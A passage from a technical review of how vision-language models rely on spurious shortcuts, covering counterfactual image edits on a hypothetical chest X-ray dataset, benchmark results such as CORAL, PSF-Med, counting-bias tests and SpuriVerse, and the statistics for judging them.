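A model that ignores the image passes every invariance test, including those for the drain, the hospital marker, the scanner and the patient's sex. The problem shows only in its lung-edge effect, which is also zero. A model that answers at random fails the invariance tests, and its answers often change when the lung edge does, but they change just as often after a placebo edit.

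In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) measured how often VLMs change their answers when questions about chest X-rays are reworded. They collected 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings that a language model had judged equivalent, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax". The rate of changed answers ranged from 3% to 37% across nine VLMs. For 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, they also replaced the X-ray with a blank image or another patient's X-ray.

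| Model | Flips after rewording | Same answer with a blank image | Answer changes with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent of the three, but it also gave the same answer without the image 85% of the time. Some of its consistency may come from associating certain questions with certain answers. An unchanged answer to any single question does not prove this, since a model that correctly finds no pneumothorax in the X-ray may also answer "no" when given a blank image. The consistency ranking is also less certain than it appears in the table. Sadanandan and Behzadan also report results for individual rewordings on a broader set of questions from the same hospital, where MedGemma-4B changed its answer less often than the larger model,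 by 6.7% to 10.6%.

Fine-tuning can make a model more consistent but less accurate. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained a low-rank adapter on all 34 layers of MedGemma-4B, its flip rate per rewording fell from 6.7% to 3.3% on the Boston data, so a test of rewordings alone would have favoured the adapted model. But on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the adapted model's accuracy was 40.0%, compared with 59.0% for the original.

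Two good averages can hide a problem because the model may succeed on different patients in each. Suppose a model's diagnosis follows the lung edit in 80% of patients and stays the same after drain edits in 80%. The share of patients for whom it does both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Counting the patients for whom the model diagnoses all four versions correctly removes this uncertainty. With a cut-off of 0.5, model B passes this test and model A fails it, because model A misses the collapsed lung without a drain and reports a collapse in the normal lung with one.

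### Replacing the whole image

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* applies cruder interventions, changing the image while keeping the wording of the question fixed. It uses 100 questions from each of four medical datasets: PathVQA (pathology), VQA-RAD (radiology), and PMC-VQA and SLAKE (several kinds of image).

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Real | The original image |
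| Blank | A uniform grey image |
| Shuffled | The original image with its patches randomly rearranged |
| No image | Only the question |
| Hard negative | A similar image with a different recorded answer |
| Corrupted | The original with noise, blur, compression artefacts or 30% of it hidden |

Several metrics are differences in accuracy. The Visual Reliance Score is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the shuffled one. Blank Drop and the Hard-Negative Gap are calculated the same way, but with blank and hard-negative images instead of shuffled ones. Other metrics compare a model's answers to the same question. The Visual Hallucination Rate is the share of questions that a model gets right with the shuffled image but wrong with the real one. Image Sensitivity is the share of answers that stay the same after shuffling, so lower values mean greater sensitivity. For models that write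 out their reasoning, two further metrics measure how often they describe visual details and how often those descriptions remain when the image is removed.

The paper compares four models with 7 billion parameters each. One is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM. Two are versions of it that other researchers had trained using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Each was trained on about 23,000 medical questions, one with text only and the other with images. The fourth is CORAL, the paper's own fine-tuned version.

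| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Trained on text | Trained on images | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 0.565 | 0.563 | 0.588 | 0.633 |
| Accuracy, blank image | 0.435 | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.510 |
| Accuracy, shuffled image | 0.438 | 0.458 | 0.488 | 0.468 |
| Accuracy, no image | 0.345 | 0.470 | 0.548 | 0.508 |
| Accuracy lost without the image | 0.220 | 0.093 | 0.040 | 0.125 |
| Right only with the shuffled image | 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.133 | 0.060 |
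| Answer unchanged by shuffling | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.603 | 0.698 |

The paper calls the fifth row the Visual Benefit Rate and defines it as the share of questions that a model gets right with the image and wrong without it. But for every model, the printed value equals the difference between the two accuracies, so it is the net loss of accuracy when the image is removed.

The version trained on images loses only 4 points when it gets no image, so training on medical images evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will need them. *Beyond Accuracy*, an earlier paper with three of the same authors, also examined the written reasoning of the first three models, which described visual details in 68% to 74% of their responses. In 38% to 43% of all responses, the models described such details but gave the same answer when the image was shuffled. An explanation that mentions a lung edge is therefore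 weak evidence that the model used that edge to reach its answer.

The meaning of "shuffled" in these results is somewhat uncertain. *Beyond Accuracy* reports the same values for the three models, apart from rounding, but describes the shuffled condition as an image from another question rather than rearranged patches. Rearranged patches keep the colour and texture of the original, which may be enough to recognise a type of scan or tissue stain, while an image from another question may not show the same organ.

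### Rewarding a change of answer

CORAL's training is meant to make ignoring the image unprofitable. For each training question with image x, the procedure finds a hard negative x⁻, the image most similar to x according to CLIP among those with a different recorded answer. If a* is the correct answer and a(x) the model's answer to the same question with image x, the reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[a(x)=a^*] + 0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[a(x)\neq a(x^-)]$$

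A correct answer that changes with the image gets a reward of 1.5, a correct answer that doesn't change gets 1, and a wrong answer that changes gets 0.5. The model generates eight answers to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Training updates only a low-rank adapter and uses 5,778 pairs of images.

The reward doesn't check whether the answer to the hard negative is correct, so the model can earn it with any changed answer. The rule for choosing pairs compares recorded answers without requiring that both images came with the same question, so one image might have the answer "left lung" and the other "yes" only because the questions differed. In all three sources of training pairs, the highest similarity was 1.00 after rounding, so some pairs may be practically identical images. For those pairs, the reward would encourage the model to change its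 answer for no visual reason.

The results are mixed. After training, accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.633, and the share of questions the model answered correctly only when the image was shuffled fell from 0.140 to 0.060. But shuffling the image left 69.8% of CORAL's answers unchanged, compared with 51.8% before training, and the drop in accuracy without the image shrank from 0.220 to 0.125.

| Out of 400 questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CORAL |
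|---|---|---|
| Right with both images | 119 | 163 |
| Right only with the real image | 107 | 90 |
| Right only with the shuffled image | 56 | 24 |
| Wrong with both images | 118 | 123 |

CORAL answered 27 more questions correctly with the real image. Of its correct answers, 44 more stayed correct when the image was shuffled, and 17 fewer became wrong. The gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that more of its answers depend on how the parts of an image are arranged. The Visual Reliance Score still rose from 0.128 to 0.165, because shuffling turned wrong answers into correct ones much less often and correct answers into wrong ones only slightly less often.

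In CORAL's favour, the changes that shuffling still causes in its answers are more sensible. Shuffling turned about two right answers wrong for every wrong answer it turned right in the original model, and almost four in CORAL. If training had only made the answers more stable, both kinds of change would have become rarer in similar proportions. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* attributes the drop in answers that were right only with shuffled images to the reward, which discourages errors that don't depend on the image. It also acknowledges that the increase in unchanged answers is unfavourable, and suggests giving more weight to the reward for changing answers.

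The smaller drop in score without an image is harder to interpret. The original model scored much lower with no image than with a blank one, 0.345 against 0.435, although neither condition provides visual evidence. It may often have failed to give a usable answer when the image was missing. If so, part of what CORAL learned may have been to answer anyway, which would shrink the drop without making CORAL less reliant on real images. The drop with a blank image barely changed, from 0.130 to 0.123.

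These findings support the claims that CORAL answers such questions more accurately and that shuffling an image is less likely to improve its answers, but not the claim that its answers depend on the image more often. They also don't show that the reward for changing caused the improvement, since the paper has no comparison model trained on the same questions with a reward for accuracy alone. The most direct test would be whether CORAL now distinguishes an image from its hard negative, which is what the reward trains it to do, but the paper doesn't report this for CORAL.

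The measured sensitivity also depends on which part of the response is compared. When the researchers compared full responses, only 0.3% of the original model's responses were the same after shuffling, compared with 61.5% of CORAL's. This comparison exaggerates the original model's sensitivity because that model writes long explanations that rarely match word for word. The table avoids this problem by comparing only the final answers.

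### How certain are the differences?

Each edited image shares a patient and a question with its original, so statistical tests should compare the two as a pair. Some questions are easy in every version and others hard, and pairing removes this variation. The paired bootstrap draws a new sample from the full set of questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the results on original and edited images. After thousands of samples, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If an analyst makes several edits of one X-ray, or has several X-rays of one patient, the bootstrap should draw patients instead of images.

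For CORAL, accuracy rose by 6.7 points across 10,000 such samples (interval 0.75 to 12.5). The share of answers that were right only with a shuffled image fell by 8.0 points (interval 4.25 to 11.75). The Visual Reliance Score also rose, but the interval for the increase included zero, so it could be due to chance.

The paper lists its small sample and the overlap between training and test collections as limitations. Of its four collections, only VQA-RAD contributed no training pairs. CORAL's accuracy there rose by 6 points (interval −6 to +18), so there is no clear evidence that the accuracy gain extends to a new collection. The drop in answers that were right only with a shuffled image was largest on VQA-RAD, at 14 points (interval 8 to 21), so overlap is unlikely to explain that drop. Accuracy rose most on PMC-VQA, by 15 points. It fell by 5 points on PathVQA, which supplied more than half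 of the training pairs, although the interval for the fall included zero.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, the model trained on text answered 56% of 100 PathVQA questions correctly with the real images and 65% with shuffled ones. The paper treats this as evidence that the model does better with the wrong images, but the result is uncertain with so few questions. The interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the real images to 5 points better.

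McNemar's test is another way to compare paired answers. It uses only the cases where the two conditions disagree. If b questions are right only with the real image and c only with the shuffled one, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if both kinds of disagreement were equally likely. The counts in the table give 16.0 for the original model and 38.2 for CORAL, so both did better with the real images by more than chance would explain. When disagreements are few, an exact calculation is better. *Conviction Without Evidence* compared how often a model abandoned its verdict when challenged, with a real image and with a blank one. Eight items changed only with the real image and two only with the blank one. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven 11% of the time.

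McNemar's test detects only a net difference, so it can miss an intervention that changes many answers in both directions. If erasing a drain corrects 50 diagnoses and makes another 50 wrong, the statistic is zero even though 100 answers changed. To test whether the drain affects the answers at all, the analyst should instead compare the number of patients whose answers change only after the drain edit with the number whose answers change only after the placebo edit.

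A result that isn't statistically significant does not establish invariance. If erasing the drain flips no answers in 100 patients, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with 20 patients it could be as high as about 14%. Before testing, the analyst should decide what flip rate would be acceptable and then collect enough X-rays for the upper confidence limit on the flip rate to fall below it.

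### Needing the image and needing the right feature

A model can depend heavily on an image and still use the wrong part of it. If an analyst blanks the invented hospital's X-rays, both the drain rule and the lung-edge rule always answer "no pneumothorax". Accuracy falls from 92.5% to 50% for the drain rule and from 88% to 50% for the lung-edge rule, so the drain rule appears to rely more on the image even though it is the shortcut. Swapping in a random patient's X-ray changes about half of the answers for either rule.

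The CORAL reward has the same limitation. If a patient with pneumothorax has a drain and the hard negative shows neither, a model can earn the full reward by using only the drain. The model has to use the lung edge when both X-rays show a drain or neither does. Choosing images by similarity may produce many such pairs, but CLIP's similarity covers the whole image, so it doesn't guarantee a match on any particular feature.

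A swap is also harder to interpret when the two images are similar. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* reports a separate test of related models, in which replacing an image with its nearest neighbour lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The small drop on medical questions may mean that the models can't tell similar medical images apart. But two similar X-rays can also support the same answer, in which case a good model should not change its answer.

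### Changing the count on a familiar object

Counting tests can isolate the relevant feature more precisely. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made 1,392 altered images of familiar objects and patterns. They used image generators for animals and logos, with people reviewing the results, and code for the rest. Counting gives the same answer as what the model learned in training about the object when the image is unaltered, but a different answer when it is altered.

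Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all identified every subject and gave every count correctly on unaltered images. On the altered images, their accuracies ranged from 13.88% to 20.25%, with a mean of 17.05%.

| Subject | Example of an alteration | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A bird with three legs | 2.12% |
| Game boards | An extra row | 2.26% |
| Logos | An Adidas logo with four stripes | 6.13% |
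| Flags | A missing star | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | A missing piece | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions | Circles that really do differ in size | 50.87% |

The illusions raise the mean because they use yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score 50%, and include unaltered versions. The mean for the other six subjects is 11.4%.

Vo and colleagues also measured how often models gave the wrong answer that prior knowledge would suggest, such as four legs for a dog with five. These answers made up 75.70% of all answers. This measure helps distinguish reliance on prior knowledge from poor counting, which would produce many different wrong numbers. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and lowered the share of these expected answers to 35.12%, so the background contributed to the errors.

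The benchmark can't entirely separate errors caused by bias from errors caused by difficulty, because some altered logos are small and people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with 554 pairs of images, mostly with small counts and clearly visible parts. People counted correctly in 98.9% of the original images and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 VLMs fell from 91.6% on the originals to 49.5% on the altered images, where 77% of the errors were the usual count for that object.

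Some of these models are newer than those in Vo and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the original images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B did best on the altered images, with 64.6%. The researchers turned reasoning off for these results. Turning it on in four models raised their average accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points.

The higher scores in this study aren't evidence that models have improved since 2025, because the images and questions are different. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) is a closer comparison because it tested 14 models on four of the subjects Vo and colleagues used. Its most effective change to the images and questions both flipped the image and replaced familiar terms. This raised accuracy to only 20.7%, and 58.9% of answers still matched prior knowledge.

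Models trained specifically to count did better in Vo and colleagues' study, with a mean accuracy of 36.02%, so training on the relevant task can reduce the problem without eliminating it. The other models had learned their expectations from general data. If a hospital fine-tunes such a model, the model could therefore retain shortcuts that did not come from the hospital's X-rays.

Adding a feature can also have a very different effect from removing it. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the images with missing parts, but for only 22% to 36% of those with extra parts. In the X-ray example, a model might respond strongly when a drain or a collapsed lung edge is added and hardly at all when it is removed. Analysts should report the results for additions and removals separately before averaging them.

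## Fine-tuning on counterfactual examples

Edits that reveal a shortcut can also provide training data for removing it. Changing the causal feature and the correct answer together teaches the model sensitivity to that feature. For example, an editor closes the gap beside a collapsed lung and changes the label to "no pneumothorax". Changing a spurious feature while keeping the answer, such as by erasing a chest drain, teaches invariance to it.

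### What the edits add to the training set

Suppose the invented hospital applies each recipe to all 1,000 of its X-rays. The lung edits reverse every diagnosis and leave the drains unchanged. The drain edits remove every existing drain and add one to each X-ray that had none.

| Group | Original X-rays | Added by lung edits | Added by drain edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 450 | 25 | 50 |
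| Pneumothorax, no drain | 50 | 475 | 450 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 25 | 450 | 475 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 475 | 50 | 25 |

With either recipe, the drain rule correctly classifies 925 of the original X-rays but only 75 of the added ones, so its accuracy on the combined 2,000 falls from 92.5% to 50%. If the edited lung edges are as easy to read as the originals, the lung-edge rule stays at 88% accuracy, and training now favours it.

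A hospital might make only the easier edits, since closing the gap around a collapsed lung requires inventing less of the image than drawing a convincing collapse. The next table shows what an ideal model would learn from such partial sets of edits. The last two columns give the probability of pneumothorax it would assign to the two kinds of X-ray where the cues conflict.

| Training set | Drain rule's accuracy | Collapsed edge, no drain | Normal edge, drain |
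|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5% | 43.6% | 71.1% |
| With all lung edits or all drain edits | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| With closed gaps only | 65% | 41.1% | 11.4% |
| With erased drains only | 64.4% | 88% | 71.1% |

Editing chest X-rays to close the air gap but keep the drain stops the model from diagnosing pneumothorax in lungs that have re-expanded around a drain. The model still misses untreated collapses, because the training set contains no more of them than before. Erasing the drains instead corrects those misses, but the model still diagnoses pneumothorax in re-expanded lungs with drains. Both edits reduce the accuracy of predicting pneumothorax from the presence of a drain by about the same amount, so that accuracy alone doesn't show which patients the edits have helped.

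The two recipes also differ in their effect on features that nobody edits. Suppose 300 of the 500 patients with pneumothorax have the hospital marker on their X-rays, compared with 100 of the 500 without it. Each lung edit creates a copy with the opposite label and keeps any marker, so 400 of the 1,000 X-rays in each class have one and the correlation disappears. Drain edits keep both the label and the marker, so the correlation stays as strong as it was, with markers on 600 X-rays in the pneumothorax class and 200 in the other. Unlike drain edits, which address only drains, lung edits can therefore weaken shortcuts that nobody has discovered. Giving the rare groups more weight in training could also balance drains across the labels, but this method works only for features that somebody has recorded.

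The invariance recipe suits cases where the analyst can name the unwanted feature but would struggle to edit the causal one. *They're All Doctors* (2024) applies it to social bias, using diverse synthetic counterfactuals to weaken associations such as that between occupation and appearance. The model should recognize a doctor in a picture regardless of who the doctor is. Editing the features that make someone look like a doctor would teach this less directly.

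### Training a model to notice a changed image

The COCO-Counterfactuals pairs described earlier follow the sensitivity recipe, and CORAL's reward for changing an answer does something similar with real images. An early method applied the recipe to a model's features instead of its images. He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *CPL*, short for counterfactual prompt learning, froze CLIP's two encoders and trained only a prompt, a series of numbers placed before the name of each class, and a small network that adapts it to the image. They mixed an image's features v with the features v⁻ of an image from a class with a similar description:

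$$v' = (1-u)\circ v + u \circ v^-$$

Here ∘ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, and u sets how much of each entry to replace. Training minimizes u subject to a classifier predicting the other class, then adjusts the prompt so that it matches the original features better than it matches the mixture. Accuracy on classes absent from training rose by a relative average of 3.55% across seven datasets.

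He et al. call the replaced features non-spurious because replacing them changes the predicted label. That reasoning fails if the classifier already uses a shortcut. If a classifier relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, for example, removing the drain may be the smallest change that produces "no pneumothorax", and training would then treat the drain as non-spurious.

In *CF-VLM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) edit the caption before the image. They use a language model to change exactly one thing in a photograph's caption, such as the colour, position or number of objects, or whether a player hits the ball. They then use the image generator SDXL to make a matching image. They pair this image with the new caption in one kind of example and with the old caption, which no longer fits, in the other.

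Let S(I,T) be the similarity between image I and caption T. Training minimises

$$L = L_{align} + 0.45\,L_{csd} + 0.55\,L_{fcd}$$

The alignment loss is CLIP's usual one, which pulls matching images and captions together. For a batch of N original pairs, it is

$$L_{align} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{S(I_i,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S(I_i,T_j)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{S(I_i,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S(I_j,T_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

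The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count.

The fine-grained causal discrimination loss uses J edited images with the old caption:

$$L_{fcd} = \max\left(0,\ \max_{j} S(I^{edit}_j,T) - S(I,T) + 0.30\right)$$

The loss is zero when the caption's fit to the original image exceeds its fit to the most confusing edited image by at least 0.30.

The counterfactual scenario discrimination loss uses K edited images with their new captions:

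$$L_{csd} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\ S(I'_k,T'_k) - S(I,T) + 0.25\right)$$

This loss is odd because it penalises the model unless the original image-caption pair scores at least 0.25 higher than the edited pair, even though both pairs are correct. "A green apple" describes a green apple as well as "a red apple" describes a red one, so the content doesn't justify the difference. However, all the edited images are synthetic, so a model could reduce both counterfactual losses by recognising SDXL's output and giving it a low similarity to every caption.

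Zhang and colleagues tested the result on three compositional matching benchmarks, which measure whether a model can tell the right caption from one with a changed object, attribute or relation.

| Model and benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | CF-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, ConMe | 49.73 | 54.43 | 59.13 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, ARO | 60.80 | 71.20 | 89.35 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, VL-Checklist | 71.30 | 74.60 | 88.40 |
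| Qwen-VL 7B, ConMe | 79.50 | 82.60 | 87.57 |
| Qwen-VL 7B, ARO | 79.85 | 86.75 | 93.20 |
| Qwen-VL 7B, VL-Checklist | 86.63 | 87.87 | 90.57 |

The gains can't come only from recognising synthetic images, because these benchmarks change the caption and keep the image. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning are about 18 points for CLIP on ARO, about 14 for CLIP on VL-Checklist, and between 3 and 6 elsewhere. ConMe offers two captions per image, so guessing would score 50%, and CLIP is still within ten points of that after training. For Qwen-VL, a fairer comparison is fine-tuning with mismatched captions as extra negatives, which already reached 84.13 on ConMe and 87.5 on ARO.

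The counterfactual losses may not account for the whole gain. In the paper's comparison of losses, CLIP trained with the alignment loss alone scored 56.2 on ConMe, although ordinary fine-tuning, which uses the same loss, scored 54.43. About 1.8 points of the 4.7-point gain therefore appeared without either counterfactual loss. The paper is also inconsistent about the method, with one counterfactual per original pair in the main text but four in the appendix, and estimates of the extra compute that range from under 25% more GPU time to five times the training time. Anyone comparing this method with ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed compute budget would need to settle these details first.

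The evidence supports the claim that the models have become more sensitive to changes that make a caption false, which is narrower than Zhang and colleagues' claim of better causal reasoning. None of the three losses penalizes a change in score when an edit leaves the caption true. That would take a further term, such as |S(I′,T) − S(I,T)| for an irrelevantly edited image I′. If a hospital trained a model this way with the caption "pneumothorax", the losses would not penalize a change in the caption's score when the drain was erased from the image. If the caption were "pneumothorax with a drain in place", erasing the drain would count as a critical edit, and training would make the model more sensitive to drains. That sensitivity is correct for matching captions but doesn't help with diagnosis. The benchmarks can't reveal this problem because they contain no domain-specific shortcuts.

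### Learning from many shortcuts at once

An analyst who edits only drains may worry about undiscovered shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on some spurious correlations helps it with others. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks, of which GPT-4o answered 11,225 wrongly. They then had GPT-4o identify which of these errors came from spurious correlations and propose the misleading features. This left 1,717 questions, of which human annotators accepted 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and a model may wrongly conclude that it is raining.

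Yang and colleagues tested each suspected correlation on new images. They used GPT-4o to write two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without, and Stable Diffusion to generate ten images from each. They kept a correlation if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 correlations, each with one original image and ten synthetic images that contain the feature, for a total of 1,364 questions.

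Ten images is a small sample for such a test. If a model answers correctly for 70% of the images with or without the feature, and its answers are independent, a drop of at least 30 points occurs by chance 11% of the time. With three such models, at least one would show such a drop 29% of the time. Since 124 of the 194 candidates passed, chance can't explain most of them, but it may explain some. The images with and without the feature also came from separate descriptions, so they could differ in other ways.

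The next table gives the accuracy of 15 models on the original images, the synthetic images, and ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

| Model | Original images | Synthetic images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.06 | 51.45 | 82.02 |
| o3 | 29.03 | 50.00 | 85.48 |
| GPT-4o | 15.32 | 47.02 | 82.74 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.10 | 42.90 | 78.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.87 | 42.82 | 79.76 |
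| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.90 | 42.58 | 73.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.90 | 42.42 | 77.58 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.45 | 38.06 | 78.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.42 | 37.42 | 78.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.16 | 34.60 | 80.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.39 | 34.35 | 76.85 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 29.84 | 31.69 | 72.74 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 15.32 | 31.53 | 72.58 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.97 | 24.60 | 64.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.77 | 23.39 | 73.55 |
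| Random guessing | 40.70 | 40.70 | 40.70 |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original images, partly because the selection kept only images that had already misled GPT-4o. The 30 to 50 point gap between synthetic images and ordinary questions also overstates the effect of the features, since the questions differ. A matched comparison would use the synthetic images without the feature, but the study used those only to select the correlations.

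Warning the models in the prompt about spurious features helped more than asking for step-by-step reasoning. On the original images, the warning raised GPT-4o's score from 16.13% to 41.94% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 37.90% to 51.61%. For the fine-tuning experiment, Yang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on 70% of the correlations, used 10% to choose the best version and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with five different splits.

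| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.60 | 73.44 | 35.20 | 81.20 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.80 | 71.20 | 34.40 | 79.84 |
| Original misleading images | 59.20 | 66.48 | 45.60 | 81.36 |
| Synthetic misleading images | 80.00 | 56.80 | 78.40 | 67.20 |
| Synthetic and ordinary | 71.20 | 64.72 | 64.80 | 74.48 |

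The figures for unseen correlations are rough because they come from only about 25 original images per split. Even so, training on some correlations clearly helped with others. Training on a similar number of ordinary questions helped little, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Familiarity with synthetic images doesn't explain it either, since the test images were not synthetic.

It is less clear what the models learned. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to consider the whole scene, and that their accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 points because shortcuts had helped with those questions. But in every misleading training image, the prominent feature suggests the wrong answer, so a model could do well by rejecting the most obvious answer. This would also help on unseen correlations and hurt on ordinary questions. Testing the models on images in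 which an umbrella does accompany rain would distinguish between these explanations. Including such images would also improve the training data, because a model can't learn to ignore umbrellas from examples where an umbrella always indicates sunshine.

### When counterfactual data fail

Studies of text show more precisely how the choice of edits affects learning. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The wording of many hypotheses reveals the answer. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) used data in which editors had revised either the premise or the hypothesis to change the correct answer. A model that saw only the hypothesis reached 69% accuracy on ordinary examples. Retraining it on the original and revised examples together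 reduced this to 44%, so the revisions removed much of the shortcut.

The same paper compared models that saw both sentences but trained on different revisions.

| Training examples | Ordinary test | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
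| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |

Training on revised premises raised accuracy on them by 27 points but lowered it on the other two tests. Training on all the data combined worked well on every kind of revision, but accuracy on ordinary examples was four points lower than after training on the same number of original examples.

Success on revised examples may not extend to other new data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding revised examples improved performance on other datasets, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples worked equally well. The revised examples sometimes made models less robust to difficult test cases. A hospital should therefore compare training on edited X-rays with training on an equal number of new real ones,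 if it can get them.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) identifies two ways narrow edits can fail. The model may learn only the features that the edits change, and the edits may strengthen other spurious correlations. Both can happen with X-rays. When a patient lies flat, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) may show as an unusually deep angle at the base of the chest instead of a visible lung edge. Suppose 100 patients with pneumothorax show both signs and no healthy patient shows the deep angle. If an editor adds a copy of each of those 100 X-rays with the gap at the lung edge closed, the angle unchanged and the label switched to healthy, the chance of pneumothorax given a deep angle falls from 100% to 50% in the training set. The model then learns to disregard a genuine sign. Lung edits break the link between the label and everything unedited,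 which helps against unknown shortcuts but also weakens genuine evidence elsewhere in the image.

Counterfactual edits strengthen a shortcut when the editor changes the shortcut feature along with the causal one. A generator trained on X-rays from the invented hospital might add a drain whenever it adds a collapsed lung, and remove the drain whenever it removes the collapse. All 1,000 added X-rays would then fit the rule that a drain means a collapsed lung, and the rule's accuracy would rise from 92.5% to 96%.

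Even a perfectly balanced set can fail if the editor leaves traces in the images. A model that recognises edited X-rays can apply the drain rule to the originals and the opposite rule to the edited ones. It would then be right 92.5% of the time with either recipe, compared with 88% if it used the lung edge. In the clinic, where no X-ray contains such traces, it would follow the drain rule as before. The remedy is to give every original a placebo edit with the same tool before training, so that traces no longer distinguish the two halves of the data. A separate classifier, trained to tell original from edited examples, can show whether this has worked. The final test should use different patients and, ideally, a different editor, because a model that has learned to recognise one editor's output could pass a test made with it.

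### Editing at prediction time

A hospital that can't retrain its model can edit each new input and average the model's predictions. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, do this with CLIP's embeddings, which avoids generating images. They first split an image's embedding into contributions from its patches. Patches that resemble one of the class names count mostly towards an object embedding x, and the rest count towards a background embedding z. The method then combines the object with M other backgrounds zₘ, taken from a collection of scenes, from other images in the batch or from written descriptions:

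$$C(x,z_m) = \alpha x + (1-\alpha) z_m$$

For each class, the score of a combined embedding is its similarity to the class name minus a multiple of the new background's similarity to that name. The final prediction mixes the average of these scores with a similarly corrected score for the original image.

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Fine-tuning one CLIP model on counterfactual examples, with backgrounds from a collection of scenes, raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 34.55% to 79.16% and its average accuracy from 64.88% to 79.96%. The gains were smaller on UrbanCars, which pairs types of car with backgrounds and other objects. When the backgrounds came from written descriptions, accuracy on UrbanCars images with an unusual background rose from 37.2% to 48.0%.

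Peng and colleagues' method relies on CLIP to identify which patches belong to the object. This works for a bird in front of a lake. But if CLIP has learned to associate drains with the word "pneumothorax", it would count patches showing a drain as part of the object, and the method would reproduce the shortcut in every new combination.

Naming the shortcut and editing it directly avoids this problem, but leaves the question of how to average the results. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, analyse it for text. An editor τ(x,s) produces a version of the input x for each value s of the shortcut, and the prediction is a weighted average of the model's outputs M:

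$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x,s))$$

They prove that the best weight for each shortcut value is its probability among training cases with the same label-relevant content. In the X-ray example, 79.8% of the training X-rays with a collapsed-looking lung edge have a drain. The combined model scores such an edge at 99.2% with a drain and 43.6% without one. The weighted average is 88%, which is exactly the probability based on the lung edge alone. For a normal-looking edge, the weighted average is 12%.

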